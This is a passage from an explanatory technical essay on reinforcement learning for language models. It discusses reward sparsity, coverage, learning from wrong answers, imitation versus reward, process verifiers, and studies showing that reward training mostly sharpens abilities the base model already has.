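Zhu and colleagues tested how far this can go. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight samples per problem. One version learned only from its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another only from its right answers. They then drew 256 samples per problem on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. This table gives the share of problems solved, in percent:

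| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone never directly reinforced a right answer, but it raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO. It also kept pass@256 at the base model's level and left the model's outputs about as varied as before. Training on right answers alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points and made the outputs much less varied.

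This is good evidence that redistribution can make a model more reliable, but weak evidence that it helps the model reach new answers. On MATH, pass@256 didn't rise. The improvement on AIME 2025 amounts to two more problems out of 30. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the method refines what the model already knows.

A second model, Qwen3-4B, supports that reading. In its "thinking" mode, it reasons at length and solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. Punishing wrong answers raised its accuracy to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while rewarding right answers alone didn't improve it. The model already had the ability, but didn't show it in the mode they were training. Both models come from the Qwen family, whose base models are strong at mathematics, so punishment may do less for a model with weaker second choices.

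A group of eight wrong answers still changes the weights under Zhu and colleagues' formula, because each answer earns −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero for every answer, so the same group contributes nothing to the update. Whether a model can learn from a group with no correct answers therefore depends on how the training method processes the rewards.

### Lessons from other prompts

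The second way is through the model's weights, which it uses for every prompt. An update that makes output y more probable on prompt x also affects another output y′ on another prompt x′. For a small step, the change in log π(y′|x′) is approximately

step size × advantage of y × (∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′))

The dot product is positive if the weight changes that make y more likely on x also tend to make y′ more likely on x′. This can happen even if the model has never sampled y′.

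Suppose a model trains on small sudokus with only two or three blanks, where it often succeeds, and its accuracy per digit rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If this skill carries over fully to the small sudoku with twelve blanks, the model's chance of solving it rises from 1 in 4,096 to 28%, even if it never produced a full solution to such a puzzle during training.

In real models, training on some prompts can improve answers to others. *DeepSeekMath* reports that after reinforcement learning on English questions related to GSM8K and MATH, accuracy also rose on two Chinese benchmarks, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. The model could already solve most of these problems, so this result shows that the training improved answers to other prompts, but not that it let the model produce answers it couldn't produce before. Experiments on transfer from easy problems to hard ones test that more directly.

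The dot product can also be negative, in which case learning one prompt makes the model worse at another. Mei and Osband give an example in which two situations share weights but need opposite changes to them, and their training rule gets stuck at a poor compromise.

### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a right answer y* and adjusts the weights along ∇log π(y*), regardless of what the model samples. The policy gradient contains the same term multiplied by the probability π(y*), because the model has to sample y* before it can learn from it.

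In the two-output example, removing this factor changes the gradient from p(1 − p) to 1 − p. The push on the right answer is now strongest when the model is least likely to give it. This table shows roughly how many steps it takes to raise the right answer's probability to one half, again with exact gradients and a step size of 1:

| Starting probability | From a reward | From a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
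| 1 in 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 15 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 22 |

The time grows like 1/p₀ with a reward, but only like the logarithm of 1/p₀ with a demonstration.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on correct labels with training on reward in image classification, where both are possible. One classifier trained on the correct labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while another received only a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The first improved steadily, but the second made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many guesses per image.

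The paper then tests a method meant to get the benefit of demonstrations from the model's own correct answers. Ordinary reward training divides the summed updates from correct answers by the number of samples, but this method divides them by the number of correct answers, so a rare correct answer counts as much as a demonstration would. With enough samples, the method performed nearly as well as training on the labels.

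The remedy still works only if at least one sample succeeds. For a problem with p = 0.001, full imitation would give the gradient of p a weight of 1/p, or 1,000. With 16 samples, the method gives it an average weight of only about 16, because almost no groups contain a success. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this shortfall and divides the total number of samples unevenly between prompts. This helps if the model succeeds occasionally, but no way of dividing a limited budget will make a one-in-a-billion answer likely to appear.

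Phan and colleagues combine imitation with reward. When the model fails a problem, it tries again with part of a reference solution as a hint. If the new answer earns a higher reward than all the unaided attempts, the model trains on that answer as a response to the original prompt, without the hint. In a two-output model, they prove that training time with this method grows at most logarithmically in 1/p₀, provided that strong enough hints lead to success with at least some fixed probability. Ordinary GRPO takes time at least on the order of 1/p₀.

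Phan and colleagues let the model write its own answer because a reference solution may be terse or unlike anything the model would write, and a model that copies it may memorise it without learning to solve similar problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, are more optimistic about imitating a stronger model, which they find can introduce new patterns of reasoning. Copying a reference solution and imitating a stronger model both require someone or something that can already produce a good answer.

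## How many attempts a reward needs before it can teach

Without a demonstration, a model has to produce a right answer before a reward can reinforce it. The number of attempts this takes depends on how likely right answers are at the start and how much the model can learn from its failures.

### One hidden string, three rewards

Suppose a program hides a string of 40 binary digits and a guesser has to find it. If the reward is 1 for the exact string and 0 for anything else, each wrong guess rules out only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible strings. A guesser who never repeats a string needs about 5.5 × 10¹¹ guesses on average.

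If the reward is the number of matching digits, 41 guesses are always enough. The guesser starts with any string, changes one digit at a time and keeps each change that raises the reward. If a checker instead reports whether the hidden string starts with a given prefix, 40 questions are enough. The guesser asks whether the string starts with 0, takes a "no" to mean 1, and moves on to the next digit.

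The hidden string and the guesser's initial knowledge are the same in all three cases. Whether the guesser can find the answer in a reasonable time depends only on the form of the reward.

The same is true of policy gradients. Suppose a model draws each of the 40 digits independently, with a separate score for each position and a starting probability of one half. Under the exact-match reward, the average reward is the product of the 40 probabilities, and its derivative with respect to any one score is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. If the reward is instead the number of matching digits, the derivative is 0.25, however long the string is.

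Partial credit requires a way to judge partial answers, though. Here the program can compare a partial answer with the string, but for a problem like knapsack, judging a partial answer can be as hard as finding a complete one.

A better base model also reduces the number of attempts. This table shows the average number of independent samples needed under the exact-match reward:

| Chance that the model gets each digit right | Average number of samples |
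|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 0.7 | 1.6 million |
| 0.9 | 68 |

### Coverage as a number of samples

If π₀(S(x)) is the base model's coverage of prompt x, it needs 1/π₀(S(x)) samples on average to produce a correct output. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, average this number over prompts:

C = average over x of 1/π₀(S(x))

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. A small C, which means good coverage, also limits how often this method fails. All N samples fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most 1/(pN). Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is therefore at most C/N, so C/ε samples per prompt are enough to bring it down to ε.

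A few very hard prompts can dominate this average. If a model succeeds half of the time on 99 prompts and once in a million attempts on another, C is about 10,000, even though two samples are enough on average for nearly every prompt. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a more detailed measure called the coverage profile. It compares a model π̂ with a reference distribution π_D, such as the distribution of the training data:

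Cov_N = probability that π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N, for y drawn from π_D

The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of reference responses that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the reference is, so lower is better. If each of the 100 prompts has one right answer and the reference always gives it, Cov_N is 1% at N = 1,000. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N succeeds with roughly N samples if and only if the coverage profile is low.

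### The sharpening account of self-improvement

Coverage also matters when a model trains on its own judgements. Such training can't give the model new information, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it makes existing information easier to use. Computing the probability a model gives to a particular response is easy, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. They define "sharpening" as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it rates most highly.

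Picking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable response. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, so each response that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. One particular token follows B 90% of the time, which gives that response a probability of 0.36. The most probable response therefore starts with B, but the procedure picks A. Huang, Block and colleagues show that the procedure is guaranteed to find the best response once that response has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half too.

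Their theorems take the log-probability of a response as the model's rating of it. A model counts as sharpened if it gives its original top response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. One way to get there is to draw N responses for each of n prompts, keep the most probable response to each prompt, and fine-tune on the results. If C now refers to coverage of the top response, this takes a total number of samples of order

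C × log|Π| × log(1/δ) / (δε²)

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. The formula combines two requirements. N must be of order C/ε for the top response to appear among the samples on most prompts, and n must be of order log|Π|/(δε) for the trained model to generalise from them. A matching lower bound shows that no method that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt can do much better when δ is constant. Adapting the number of samples to each prompt reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but the cost still depends on coverage.

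The upper bound assumes that some model in Π can reproduce the distribution of selected responses. Sharpening is also useful only if the most probable response is a good one. To test this, Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This was often more accurate than picking the most probable token at each step. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, also tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct answers to MATH problems than to its incorrect ones.

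The correlation between how probable a model finds an answer and whether the answer is correct is useful but weak in some settings. In the Codex experiments, choosing samples by log-probability helped far less than choosing them with unit tests. When a model's most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes it give that answer more often.

### Why a lower pre-training loss need not mean better coverage

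Pre-training minimises the average of −log π̂(y|x) over the training text, known as the cross-entropy loss. One might expect a lower loss to mean better coverage, but an average can improve while its worst cases get worse. Suppose that each prompt has one right response, and compare two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right response | 0.05 on every prompt | 0.9 on 80% of prompts, 0.00001 on the rest |
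| Average loss | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Prompts solved with one sample | 5% | 72% |
| Prompts solved with 100 samples | 99.4% | 80% |

Model B has the lower loss and is much better for someone who wants one answer. But on a fifth of the prompts, reward training that starts from model B would almost never receive a reward.

Chen, Huang and colleagues observed a similar effect when training models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence from the data distribution, which differs from the loss only by a constant, kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

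The KL divergence does put a limit on the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

However, the divergence adds up over tokens, so this bound is often useless for long outputs. If a model's divergence averages 0.03 per token over 1,000 tokens, the total is 30. The bound then guarantees a coverage profile of 10% or less only when N exceeds 10¹³⁰.

Their main theorem gives a better guarantee. If the set of possible models includes the true data distribution, the model with the highest likelihood on the training data has a coverage profile that falls as the data grows. The bound has no explicit dependence on output length, and part of it shrinks further as N increases. The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a model gives a training response at most 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that response is at least log N lower than the true distribution's. A model that did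 this on many responses would have a lower total likelihood than the true distribution, so it could not be the maximum-likelihood model.

A model can have good coverage but a terrible loss if it misses a rare event. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and doesn't appear in 500 training examples, the best-fitting model may give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model covers 99.9% of the data.

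The theorem applies to a model that fits the training data as well as possible. Chen, Huang and colleagues construct cases where ordinary stochastic gradient descent does worse, with coverage that declines as outputs get longer, and show that rescaling the gradients can prevent this. They also suggest choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament, which favours a version if no rival gives many held-out responses at least N times as much probability. In their graph experiment, the tournament picked models with better pass@N than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

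Good coverage of the training data helps with a task only if the data contains good responses to it. Chen, Huang and colleagues also note that a good coverage profile is necessary for best-of-N, but that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown.

### Sampling many outputs but scoring few

Best-of-N scores every output it samples. If scoring is expensive, a learner might do better by choosing which outputs to score. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore count samples and reward queries separately. They study models of the form

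π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β)

where φ(x, y) is a list of d numerical features of the output, θ is the list of weights to learn, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability that the best penalised model gives any output and the probability that the base model gives it.

They prove that a learner must either score at least an eighth of all possible outputs or draw a number of samples on the order of this coefficient, up to a limit set by β and d. In the proof, one output earns a high reward, but the learner doesn't know which, and the base model rarely produces it. The learner can keep sampling from the base model until that output appears, or search for weights that make it likely. Searching for weights takes exponentially many attempts in d, because only weights very close to the right ones make the output noticeably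 more common.

The number of reward queries can be much smaller than the number of samples. If rewards depend on an output's features in a simple way, scoring a few varied outputs is enough to predict the scores of the rest. SpannerSampling, an algorithm proposed by Foster and colleagues, samples pairs of outputs from the base model and requests rewards only when a pair's features differ in a way that the scored pairs don't already represent. It then fits a reward model and uses it to filter further samples. The number of reward queries doesn't depend on coverage, although the number of samples still does.

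After learning, SpannerSampling still draws from the base model and rejects most of the samples. Producing one good output therefore takes a number of samples on the order of the coverage coefficient, so a rare output remains unlikely on the first try.

Foster and colleagues also prove that some extra filtering of this kind is necessary. An algorithm that explores only by sampling directly from models of the above form cannot always both use few reward evaluations and run in polynomial time. The proof assumes a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. It applies to any method that encourages exploration by changing only the training objective.

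### Good coverage can disappear during training

Policy-gradient training samples from the current model rather than the base model, so it depends on coverage at every step. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem where C is at most 6 at the start but training still takes exponentially long. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best output falls for a long time. To get within ε of the best possible reward, training must pass through a stage where C is exponential in 1/√ε. At ε = 0.0001, the exponent is on the order of 100.

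The proof uses exact gradients and gives each output its own score, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can explain the failure. As in Mei and Osband's three-output example, a mediocre output gains probability faster than the best one. This requires rewards between the lowest and highest values. If all rewards are 0 or 1, the update π(a) × (r(a) − average reward) raises every right output's score and lowers every wrong one's, so under the same conditions and without a KL penalty, coverage can't get worse.

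A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. It has to be weak to let the model reach a high reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after coverage has become very poor. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty towards a recent version of the model, and regularly replace that version with the current one. Each stage makes a small, safe improvement, and these add up. For models that learn weights on fixed features, the researchers prove that the base model's coverage governs how many samples and training steps several such methods need. DeepSeek's training already included resets of this kind, so the theory helps explain an existing practice.

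Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar limit from another direction. They also study models with fixed features, and assume that each prompt has one correct response and that some setting of the weights prefers each correct token by a margin of at least γ. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a version of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with roughly

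(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. If the base model does no better than random guessing on a prompt, α is k⁻ᴺ for a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and the number of queries becomes exponential in N.

In the worst case, any method that uses only outcome rewards may need exponentially many queries to reduce the average error across all prompts much below that of a base model trained with ordinary gradient descent. Changing the pre-training algorithm doesn't remove this barrier without much more labelled data. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much practice on easier prompts can help with harder ones.

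### Rewards for unfinished outputs

In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, a process reward keeps the number of queries from growing exponentially with response length. If the model can check its response after each token, the number of queries grows linearly with the response length N and, at worst, linearly with the number of possible tokens k. For 40 binary digits, k × N is 80, while kᴺ is 1.1 × 10¹². In their experiment, on prompts where the base model had almost no chance of success, the success rate rose with process rewards but stayed near zero with outcome rewards.

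Foster and colleagues get a similar reduction in attempts without rewarding individual steps. Their second algorithm can return to any prefix and sample different continuations, so the number of attempts it needs depends on coverage of each token instead of whole outputs. If the best model gives every token at most twice the probability that the base model does, the ratio for a full output of N tokens can still be 2ᴺ. But the algorithm assumes that known features predict which next token is better at every point. With only a few features and an exact-match reward, that assumption can't hold for every hidden string, because the algorithm would then find long strings in fewer guesses than the minimum needed.

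Botta and colleagues show how hard generation can be without help along the way, even under a simple rule. The output must have D binary digits, contain an even number of 1s, and have a nonzero probability under a given language model. The model draws the first D − 1 digits at random, then picks the last digit so that the number of 1s is odd, except after one secret prefix, when it makes the number even. An algorithm that can only query the model has to find that prefix, and Botta and colleagues put the expected number of queries at 2^(D−1) or more. Trying prefixes in random order would take about half that many on average, which still grows exponentially with D. With D = 41, this is the same problem as finding the hidden 40-digit string.

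A process verifier that uses only the rule would not help here, because any unfinished string can still be completed with an even number of 1s. The verifier would also need information about which continuations the model can generate.

Developers usually train process verifiers on data, so the verifiers make mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a widespread view that such errors grow with the length of the output. If any mistake is fatal, a verifier that judges each step correctly 99% of the time succeeds on 67% of 40-step outputs but only 2% of 400-step outputs.

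Backtracking makes it easier to recover from mistakes. If a guesser accepts a wrong digit, a reasonably accurate checker will reject both possible next digits, which suggests that the error came earlier. Botta and colleagues use a simple version. When the verifier rejects the text so far, their procedure erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices and continues. It can do this only a limited number of times.

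They first tested it on a small transformer trained to balance two kinds of brackets. On prefixes where the model had made a mistake, it completed the string correctly 33% of the time. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, accuracy rose to 92%, even though the verifier was a single layer trained on about 800 strings. On 10,000 new prompts unlike the training data, four backtracks of four tokens reduced the average number of errors from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 with top-p sampling.

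How far the procedure backtracks matters because a mistake often starts before it becomes visible. In a separate test, the procedure always backtracked once, just before the known mistake. Accuracy was 37% when it erased one token and 79% when it erased eight.

The improvement was smaller on a more realistic task, in which the 7B version of CodeLlama, Meta's code model, wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking raised the share of distinct, correct test cases from 66% to 71%. The baseline's standard error was about four percentage points, so this is only modest evidence that backtracking helped.

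*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that backtracking can limit how much errors build up, provided the verifier's mistakes fit the paper's model of them. The method uses ideas from the theory of Markov chains (random processes in which each step depends only on the current state) to decide when to erase tokens.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense, and the results above support some of them better than others:

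| Condition | How well the theory supports it |
|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | The theorems assume this, since they start from a fixed reward, but don't test it |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | A rule of thumb, because SpannerSampling can learn from few checks |
| Checkers can handle many solutions at once | A rule of thumb, because this saves time but not attempts |
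| The reward closely tracks quality | Supported for process verifiers, whose errors can build up over long outputs |
| The reward ranks solutions, instead of only passing or failing them | Supported if better scores lead towards the best solution, but not otherwise |

Fast, parallel checking can greatly shorten the search. At one check per second, finding the 40-digit binary string with an exact-match reward takes about 17,000 years on average, while a million checkers working in parallel take less than a week. But each extra digit doubles the time, so the million checkers would take about 18,000 years to find a 60-digit string.

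A task can also meet all five conditions and still be out of reach. Suppose the score for a guess is the number of 1s it contains, except that the hidden string scores 41. The score is objective, instant and free of noise, and it ranks every guess. But a guesser who follows it will almost always end up with forty 1s and a score of 40, and no clue to the hidden string. A useful score has to reward progress towards the answer. The score does this in one of Wei's examples, in which Google's AlphaEvolve system searched for the smallest hexagon that fits 11 unit hexagons. Each slightly better packing can be a starting point for the next.

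Wei suggests that averaging a pass-or-fail reward over many examples gives a continuous one. This measures overall progress well, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because their average reward is still zero.

The main omission from the list is the base model's coverage. The exact-match version of the hidden string meets the first four conditions perfectly, yet it can take 68 attempts or a trillion, depending on the model. Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most easily verified benchmarks. However, people tend to design benchmarks around tasks that matter to them, which pre-training text often covers well, so this record is weak evidence about tasks where coverage is poor.

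Wei's prediction applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve", which could mean two things. If it means only that a solution exists, the prediction includes factoring numbers with thousands of digits, where answers are easy to verify but no efficient method is known for conventional computers. If it means that a model could find the solution in a practical number of attempts, then the prediction already depends on coverage, and ease of verification alone can't determine which tasks AI will solve.

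## Evidence that reward mostly draws out what the model already has

If a reward mainly reinforces answers the model already samples, a base model with enough attempts should solve most of what its trained version solves. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base and trained models many attempts at the same problems. The trained models solved many more problems with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

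### Crossing curves

This can happen if training makes a model reliable on most problems but leaves it almost no chance on the rest. Such a model solves more problems with one attempt at each than a model with a small chance on every problem, but fewer with a hundred attempts at each, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B.

Yue and colleagues mostly used trained models that other groups had released. For mathematics, these included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B, which the SimpleRLZoo project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues also tested coding models of 7B and 14B and a 7B model that reads images. They gave base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

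The curves crossed in all three areas. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but still fell behind. The base models also solved most of the problems that their trained versions solved. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. On a sample of coding problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

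To compare training methods, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, using six algorithms that included PPO and GRPO. Accuracy on new problems rose from 10% to between 24% and 28%. Pass@256 stayed within about two points of the base model's 69.1%, and three of the six algorithms ended slightly above it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set, all six ended slightly above. So the base model doesn't always win at large k, although its advantage grew as GRPO training went on:

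| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones. The later steps mostly fitted the model to the training problems and reduced its coverage. Drawing 32 samples per prompt instead of 8 during training slightly improved pass@k at large k. Adding a weak KL penalty towards the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

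These runs were short, and the models were small compared with commercial systems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Their results show what typical open training recipes did in 2025, but they do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

### Lucky guesses

Because mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, lucky guesses count as successes, and they matter much more with a thousand attempts than with one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 0.1% of the problems with one attempt but 64% with 1,024.

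The base model probably still benefits more from lucky guesses, even though models don't guess blindly, because its wrong answers are more varied. If a trained model gives the same wrong answer a thousand times, it has made only one distinct guess.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems and reached the answer by correct reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and did so on 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model's reasoning was correct on five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model's was correct on four of six.

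These samples are small, and judging reasoning by hand is difficult. Yue and colleagues print one solution as an example of the base model's correct reasoning, for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer of 73. Whether a marker would accept this solution depends on how strictly they treat arithmetic errors when the method is right.

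Wen and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Invisible Leash* that reward training appears better at encouraging correct reasoning under such measures. Some of the base models' advantage at large k in mathematics may therefore come from luck. But the stricter measure needs a judge for the reasoning, and that judge can make mistakes.

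The curves also crossed in the coding results, where guessing is a much weaker explanation because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

### Would the base model have written the same solutions?

Solving the same problems doesn't mean using the same reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity. For a solution of T tokens,

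perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Yue and colleagues collected 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME problems. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the most predictable of the base model's own solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

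Two problems are too few to support a general claim, and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and we replace one with a token whose probability is one in a million. The whole solution becomes 800,000 times less likely, but its perplexity rises only from 1.25 to 1.27. The test is reasonable evidence that training didn't give the model an unfamiliar way of writing mathematics, but much weaker evidence about whether the base model would have found the decisive idea.

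Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Unlike with reward training, the pass@k curve stayed clearly above the base model's throughout. But the distilled and reward-trained models had seen different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues made a closer comparison by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate worked solutions and another on rewards with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same dataset for both. With 256 attempts per problem, imitation matched or beat the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO did worse than the base model on four and better on two. On Minerva, DAPO solved 41% of problems with one attempt, against 36% for imitation. With 256 attempts, DAPO solved 55%, compared with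 67% for imitation and 63% for the base model. Imitation therefore widened the model's coverage on this benchmark, while reward training on the same data narrowed it.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A pass@k curve shows how many problems a model solves but not which ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared base and trained models problem by problem, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. A problem counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did:

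| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model, including ProRL, which had an unusually long training run. But most problems stayed in the first column, and training often made those much easier to solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, one attempt succeeded 12% of the time before training and 96% after. With 2,048 attempts per problem, the base and trained models both solved every problem. On a leg-counting puzzle, training raised accuracy on one attempt from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model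 solved 40% of the problems and the trained model 30%.

On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL still outperformed the base model at the largest number of samples tested. Wu, Xuan and colleagues suggest that the base model could already do the separate steps but rarely got all of them right in one attempt, and that training made it more reliable at combining them.

The researchers also found that the base model often wrote its answers in a form the checker didn't accept, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters or a fraction in a different notation. Before comparing the models, they clarified the instructions and made the checker more flexible. Without these changes, better formatting would have looked like a new ability to solve puzzles.

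Chance can also move a problem from one column to another. If both models have a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. The problem then has a 23% chance of appearing as gained and the same chance of appearing as lost. Since the two are equally likely, chance can't plausibly explain 163 losses against 36 gains. It could explain 23 against 16, because 39 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

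The sampling settings can also hide answers that the model could still produce. Both research teams used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling with p = 0.95. Token scores are divided by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.6, these become about 0.91 and 0.09, and top-p sampling keeps both. If training shifts the original probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the temperature changes them to about 0.975 and 0.025, and top-p sampling drops the second token because the first alone exceeds 0.95. An answer that needs the second token then cannot appear in any number of samples, even though the model still assigns that token a probability of 0.1.

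Yue and colleagues partly addressed this concern by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better, but the base model still outperformed it at large k. Lower variety therefore explains only part of the loss.

### Why training loses rare correct answers

Rewards of 0 or 1 couldn't cause this loss of coverage under the idealised conditions described earlier, but real training relies on small samples and uses the same weights for every prompt.

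Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, builds an explanation from these two differences. It focuses on "boundary" prompts, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Their success rates therefore range from about 0.2% to 10%. At a rate of 1%, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and the prompt then gives GRPO no learning signal. Updates from other prompts still change the shared weights and tend to make the model use its most common approaches more often, so a rare correct answer can become much rarer before training can reinforce it.

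Before training on a prompt, Zhou's remedy draws eight answers from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. Otherwise, the procedure ignores the reward for that prompt and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's answers. It repeats the check every 100 steps so that one unlucky draw doesn't determine a prompt's treatment for the whole run.

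Zhou reports a pass@256 on Omni-MATH of 73.0% with the remedy, 68.3% with ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 also improved, from 25.1% to 29.0%. But there are reasons to doubt these numbers. In a separate test on 3,000 prompts, Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary prompts but only 201 prompts overall, which is impossible if both figures count the same thing. Several scores for one GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although Zhou describes a different training run.

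The explanation is still plausible, because the arithmetic of small groups doesn't depend on these experiments. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that the loss can be avoided, since training only on wrong answers kept pass@256 on MATH at the base model's level. Zhou's method is similarly meant to keep rare answers that the base model already gives, and Zhou doesn't claim that it finds new ones.

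### Rewards that contain no information

If reward training mostly draws out existing abilities, even a poor reward might be enough to start the process. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five different rewards. The model began with an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, and these were its gains:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
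|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
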